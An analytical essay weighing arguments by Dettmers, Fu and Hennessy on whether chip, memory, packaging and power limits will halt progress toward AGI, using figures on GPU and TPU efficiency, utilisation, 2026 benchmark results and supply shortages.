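According to Dettmers, GPUs reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. Since then, he argues, manufacturers have added features that each give a gain only once: 16-bit arithmetic, matrix units, high-bandwidth memory, circuits that fetch data in the background, and then 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. Halving the number of bits three times, from 32 to 4, makes a chip about eight times as fast. One more halving would leave 2 bits, which can represent only four values. He expects better memory and packaging to help somewhat, but thinks improvements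 in how chips work together in a rack will run out in 2026 or 2027.

Epoch AI agrees that the easy gains from lower precision are mostly gone, but finds that performance per dollar is still doubling every two and a half years. Nvidia's H100 cost six times as much in 2022 as the P100 did in 2016, but delivered 17 times as much computation per dollar. The P100 had no matrix units, so Dettmers could fairly reply that part of this gain can't be repeated.

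Comparing chips at the same precision is a better test. By Google's figures, an Ironwood pod does 5.2 times as many 16-bit operations per second as the 2023 TPU v5p pod, at 1.8 times the rated power, so operations per watt rose 2.8-fold in two years. Epoch AI's spending-weighted measure of performance per dollar, which excludes gains from lower precision, rose 49% a year between 2023 and 2025.

Dettmers is therefore wrong that chips have stopped improving, but his argument about memory is stronger. Between the same two TPUs, arithmetic throughput per chip rose fivefold, while memory bandwidth rose only 2.6-fold.

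### When exponential costs become too high

Dettmers next argues that steady progress takes exponentially growing resources. He compares AI to particle physics, where each new experiment costs more and often finds less. In AI, each equal improvement takes roughly a fixed multiple of the compute needed for the previous one. He says GPUs used to improve exponentially too, which offset this growth and kept the cost of steady progress roughly constant. He argues that because GPUs have now stalled, laboratories' spending must grow exponentially instead, leaving "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".

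His general rule fits the evidence, but costs were never steady. The largest training runs have been getting 3.5 times as expensive each year, and better chips account for only about a fifth of the growth in training compute. The table uses Epoch AI's growth factors to show how long a tenfold increase in compute would take if some sources of growth stopped.

| What continues | Growth in compute per year | Years for a tenfold increase |
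| --- | --- | --- |
| Better chips, longer runs and more hardware | 5× | 1.4 |
| Longer runs and more hardware | 3.5× | 1.8 |
| More hardware only | 2.5× | 2.5 |
| Better chips only | 1.43× | 6.4 |

A tenfold increase would take about five months longer if chips stopped improving, but five years longer if budgets and run lengths stopped growing. The main limit is therefore how much money companies will spend, and how many chips and power stations it can buy.

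A rough calculation puts that limit around 2030, later than Dettmers does. A run the size of Grok 4's, the largest known in mid-2025, would cost about $500 million on Nvidia's GB300s. If the cost of the largest run keeps rising 3.5-fold a year, it will reach $6 billion in mid-2027, $75 billion in mid-2029 and more than $250 billion a year later. Anthropic already spends about $40 billion a year on computing, so $6 billion looks affordable, but $250 billion for one run probably isn't unless AI earns far more by then.

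Companies may also stop building larger models before they run out of money, if customers won't pay to use the models. Lockwood (2026) recounts in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* that OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2024 that AGI was achievable "on current hardware", which then meant Nvidia's Hopper GPUs. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a huge model that Altman described as magic. The company announced its retirement two months later and shut it down in July. The shutdown is some evidence for diminishing returns, but a model can be too expensive to serve and still be more capable than its predecessor.

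In the same essay, Dettmers notes that small Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai have reached frontier performance with few resources, and he warns that better software could turn the large laboratories' data centres into a liability. If he is right, progress can continue after hardware growth slows, which weakens the case for a hardware wall.

His conclusion also depends on his definition of AGI, which includes the ability to do physical work. He doubts that robots will do such work affordably, because data from the physical world is too expensive to collect. That is a serious argument about robots, but it has little to do with whether a digital chip can do most cognitive work.

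Dirk Bruere, a reader, pointed out in a comment on the essay that Dettmers never discusses analogue chips, which their developers expect to be far more efficient. Dettmers thinks the industry should try to make existing AI useful in more places, and he does not recommend a different kind of machine.

### Fu on unused capacity

Fu accepts that hardware has limits but thinks AI is far from reaching them. *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025), Together AI's summary of his essay, reports that training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 use only about 20% of the chips' peak performance, and that inference often uses less than 10%. Together AI has an interest in this argument because it rents out GPUs and sells software to speed them up, though that doesn't make the figures wrong.

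At 20% utilisation, better software could make training at most five times as fast, and no real program will reach the 100% utilisation that would require. The table shows the speedup at more realistic levels, and how many months of growth in training compute each speedup equals if compute grows 4.5-fold a year.

| Utilisation | Where it comes from | Gain over 20% | Equivalent growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
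| 40% | SemiAnalysis's estimate for Anthropic on Ironwood | 2.0× | 5.5 months |
| 54% | Tests with a GPT-3-sized model on H100s | 2.7× | 7.9 months |
| 58% | Google's training of PaLM on TPU v4 | 2.9× | 8.5 months |
| 80% | Large matrix multiplications alone on an H100 | 4.0× | 11 months |
| 100% | Theoretical limit | 5.0× | 13 months |

The 54% comes from *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025), which is based on tests of more than 2,000 H100s. According to a summary of the report, utilisation on the same hardware rose from 34% in January 2024 to 54% that December. Software alone had made training almost 60% faster in under a year, so Fu's headroom is real. But DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 are sparser models than GPT-3 and send more data between chips for each operation, so their utilisation may not get as high.

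Fu also expects gains from training with 4-bit numbers. In the same tests, 8-bit training was only about 1.5 times as fast as 16-bit training, even though its peak speed is twice as high, because it reached only 39.5% of that peak. If 4-bit training brings a similar gain over 8-bit and utilisation rises from 20% to 54%, training becomes about four times as fast, which equals eleven months of growth. Together AI promises an order of magnitude from better co-design of software and hardware. Utilisation and 4-bit training alone could provide that only if utilisation were perfect and 4-bit arithmetic fully doubled the speed, and the gain, like those from Dettmers's one-off features, can happen only once.

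When a chip generates text for 32 users at once, memory bandwidth can hold it to 10% of its peak arithmetic rate even if the software is perfect, so low utilisation in inference doesn't mean that a tenfold gain is available. The share of memory bandwidth that the software uses is a more useful measure. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* calculates that the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B200s would allow up to 3,047 tokens per second for one user in one of its tests. In practice GPUs fall far short of this because they lose time starting and synchronising many small routines.

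Programmers can remove much of that delay by combining the routines, which supports Fu. But SemiAnalysis also finds that the delay in reaching memory has not improved, even though bandwidth rises two- to threefold with each generation of GPUs. This supports Dettmers and Hennessy. The memory delay matters most to someone waiting on a single long chain of reasoning.

Fu also argues that the models of late 2025 lagged behind the hardware, because companies had trained them on older chips and the results of using clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs had yet to appear. The timing supports him. In August 2025, nobody was running the largest training jobs on Nvidia's GB200 systems, because they broke down too often and their software was immature. Epoch AI finds that leading chips since the V100 have typically been used for frontier training until 3.9 years after their release, so the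 effect of a new chip is spread over several years.

Although the titles of their essays suggest disagreement, Dettmers and Fu both expected AI agents to be very useful when they discussed the essays on a podcast, which Turck (2026) summarises in *The End of GPU Scaling*. Fu said that agents could already help write GPU routines, some of the hardest code in the field. Dettmers thinks AI should write more than 90% of people's code and text. In January 2026, he revealed that an AI model had produced over 95% of the text of "Why AGI Will Not Happen", mostly from what he had dictated.

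### Hennessy's call for changes at every level

Hennessy took a position between the two in his January talk. He argued that the first decade of specialised chips is nearly over and that its easy gains are "largely harvested". He said arithmetic is the easiest thing to keep improving, but that energy efficiency lags behind it. By his figures, demand for computation grows fourfold a year, about twice the growth rate of GPUs, so companies have to buy more chips and run them for longer.

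He did not conclude that AGI is impossible. In his slides, he suggested a timeline of five to ten years, with a question mark, and asked whether deep neural networks are the best basis for it. In one of his examples, a model with 14 billion parameters scored 98% as well as one with 32 billion and used a fifth of the energy. That fivefold saving exceeds the 2.8-fold gain from TPU v5p to Ironwood, though the smaller model was slightly less accurate.

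His advice to design algorithms, models, chips and memory together is sensible, and Google and OpenAI already do much of this. But he offered no way to test whether AGI needs progress on all of these or only on one.

### What AI achieved in 2026

Developments in the year after the two essays were a hard test of both. Jensen Huang of Nvidia thinks AGI has arrived, which would settle the dispute, but Sims notes in *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* that Huang had already declared it earlier in 2026, citing the popularity of AI agents. Results on specific tasks are better evidence than these declarations.

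The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients paid for, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

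Progress on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, was even faster. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reported that at launch humans could solve every environment, while leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

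That month, Anthropic also released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct.

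Anthropic and OpenAI built these systems on GPUs and conventional digital custom chips, which shows that such chips can support original mathematics and a large share of paid freelance work. The proof is also evidence against Dettmers's claim that even a superintelligence would fill gaps in what people can do without extending the frontier, because mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years.

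The results are less informative about how much hardware such abilities need. Training compute probably grew four- or fivefold between the two Remote Labor Index results, but algorithms also improved. The companies haven't published enough to separate these effects, so nobody can tell whether the scores would have risen as much on 2025 hardware. The results fit Fu's prediction that newer clusters would produce better models, but a year of improvements in training methods on the same machines could also explain them.

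GPT-6.2 Astra scored 30 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's setup than with the standard one, so much of its ability depended on the software around the model. OpenAI's setup may have used more computation per problem, but it didn't need a new chip.

Dettmers predicted that scaling would last until the end of 2027 at the latest, so part of his forecast cannot be judged yet. He had called the 2025 improvements unimpressive and said that those of 2026 and 2027 needed to be better, and the 2026 improvements clearly were.

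### What the models still can't do

The best agent still failed at nearly three fifths of the freelance projects. Reliability is a problem even on easy tasks. Google researchers built *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) from 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96 to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to answer a question correctly on every repeated try and in every slightly changed version. Visual perception caused 73% of the errors. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text, so more computation at answering time is unlikely to fix this by itself. Better training might, and that could take more chips, better methods or both.

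Learning on the job is a stronger candidate for an ability that needs new hardware, because a chip can't batch requests across copies of a model that each change their own weights. An Ironwood chip that could generate a total of 16,500 tokens per second for 316 users sharing a 70-billion-parameter model would generate 52 tokens per second if it served one user at a time.

At the $1.60 an hour that Anthropic reportedly pays for an Ironwood, each user's private copy would cost far less than a skilled worker's wage, so cost alone is a weak argument for chips with memory built into the arithmetic circuits. Supply is the difficulty, because a million people using their copies at once would need a million chips, as many as Anthropic's whole contract with Google covers. Engineers could reduce the number of chips by changing only a small part of the weights for each user and sharing the rest. Nobody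 has yet shown that either full private copies or these partial changes give a model the long-term learning ability of a person, and that is at least partly a software problem.

### Whether companies can get enough chips

Even if digital chips can support AGI, a shortage of them could still hold it back. According to Epoch AI, leaders of most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can buy. Chips and computing time already account for more than half of spending at the companies for which Epoch has figures.

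Rental prices suggest that AI laboratories still place a high value on digital chips. In March 2026, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis estimated in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that an H100 costs its owner $1.40 an hour over five years. He estimated that it would rent for about $1 an hour in 2026 if buyers could get as many of the newer Blackwell chips as they wanted. Instead, some AI laboratories had agreed to pay as much as $2.40 an hour for two or three years. The H100, released in 2022, had become more valuable with age because its replacements were scarce and newer AI models could do more with it.

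Part of the shortage comes from companies' caution. According to Patel, Anthropic deliberately ordered less computing capacity than it might need, because a wrong guess about revenue could have bankrupted it. OpenAI signed much larger contracts. When Anthropic's sales grew faster than expected, it had to look for more capacity at short notice, from less reliable suppliers or through cloud companies that take a share of its revenue.

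### Memory and packaging

Memory is the clearest shortage. SK Hynix, which supplies high-bandwidth memory to Nvidia, expects the shortage to last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The company has long-term agreements for more than half of its production in 2027 and 2028. Schoon (2026), in *RAMageddon is ready to rage on through 2030*, reports that SK Hynix has sold out through 2029. Both reports can be true if the company has promised the rest of its production to customers without long-term contracts.

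SK Hynix's profits show that the shortage is real, though the company also benefits when customers expect it to last, because they sign longer contracts. In the third quarter of 2026, its operating margin was about 80%, higher than even Nvidia's gross margin. A company that designs its own chip to avoid Nvidia's margin still has to pay SK Hynix's margin on memory.

Bao (2026), in *存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄”，应验“明年是存储最短缺年份”*, reports an industry estimate that memory makers can usually supply only 60 to 70% of what buyers ask for. At that rate, a company that wanted twice as much memory as the year before would get 1.2 to 1.4 times as much. Buyers often exaggerate their orders in a shortage, so the real gap is probably smaller.

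TSMC is also short of capacity. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (Zheng, 2026) reports that its chairman, C. C. Wei, said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large. He couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders. TSMC plans 13 new plants in Taiwan for advanced chips and packaging, but they take years to build. It had just announced another plant for 3-nanometre chips, the generation that Rubin and Jalapeño use. According to Wallstreetcn's account of the call, TSMC expects production there to begin in the first half of 2028.

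Packaging is becoming harder as accelerators grow. TSMC now makes packages five times as large as the biggest area a lithography machine can print at once, and is developing ones 14 times as large. Larger packages let designers keep adding memory and arithmetic after a single piece of silicon has reached its maximum size, but each accelerator then uses more of the scarce packaging capacity.

### Power and grid connections

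Experts disagree more about electricity. In March, Patel did not expect power to be a problem in the United States and thought ASML's lithography machines would become the main constraint by 2030. In October, SemiAnalysis (2026) reported that developers had 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction and expected 50 gigawatts of new capacity in 2027. In early November it was less sure about 2028, because a long freeze on permits in Texas had become the biggest risk to construction in the United States.

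The International Energy Agency is more worried about the grid. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026) reports that delays in grid connections and shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment are limiting growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and the agency expects some will never be built.

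If SemiAnalysis is right about 2027, Dettmers was wrong to expect that scaling would be physically infeasible by then. Patel estimates that renting a gigawatt of computing costs $10 billion to $13 billion a year, so 50 more gigawatts would cost $500 billion to $650 billion a year. Whether AI companies can earn that much is as uncertain as whether they can find the electricity.

### Serving customers and training models

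A shortage of chips for customers isn't quite the same as a shortage of chips for reaching AGI. Patel estimated that Anthropic needed four more gigawatts in 2026 just to serve its expected growth in sales, with no increase in research or training. The company could also shift hardware from serving customers to training. A million Ironwoods at 40% utilisation could do a training run ten times the size of Grok 4's in about two months, but they couldn't serve customers during that time. A laboratory can't neglect its customers for long, because their payments fund the next generation of chips.

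The shortage could also end because demand falls. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, Howell (2026) warns that today's investment in memory could lead to overcapacity. SK Hynix's shares lost half their value between the middle of 2026 and late October, partly because investors feared that delays in building data centres and poor returns would slow spending on AI. A slump would make chips easier to get, but laboratories would have less money to buy them.
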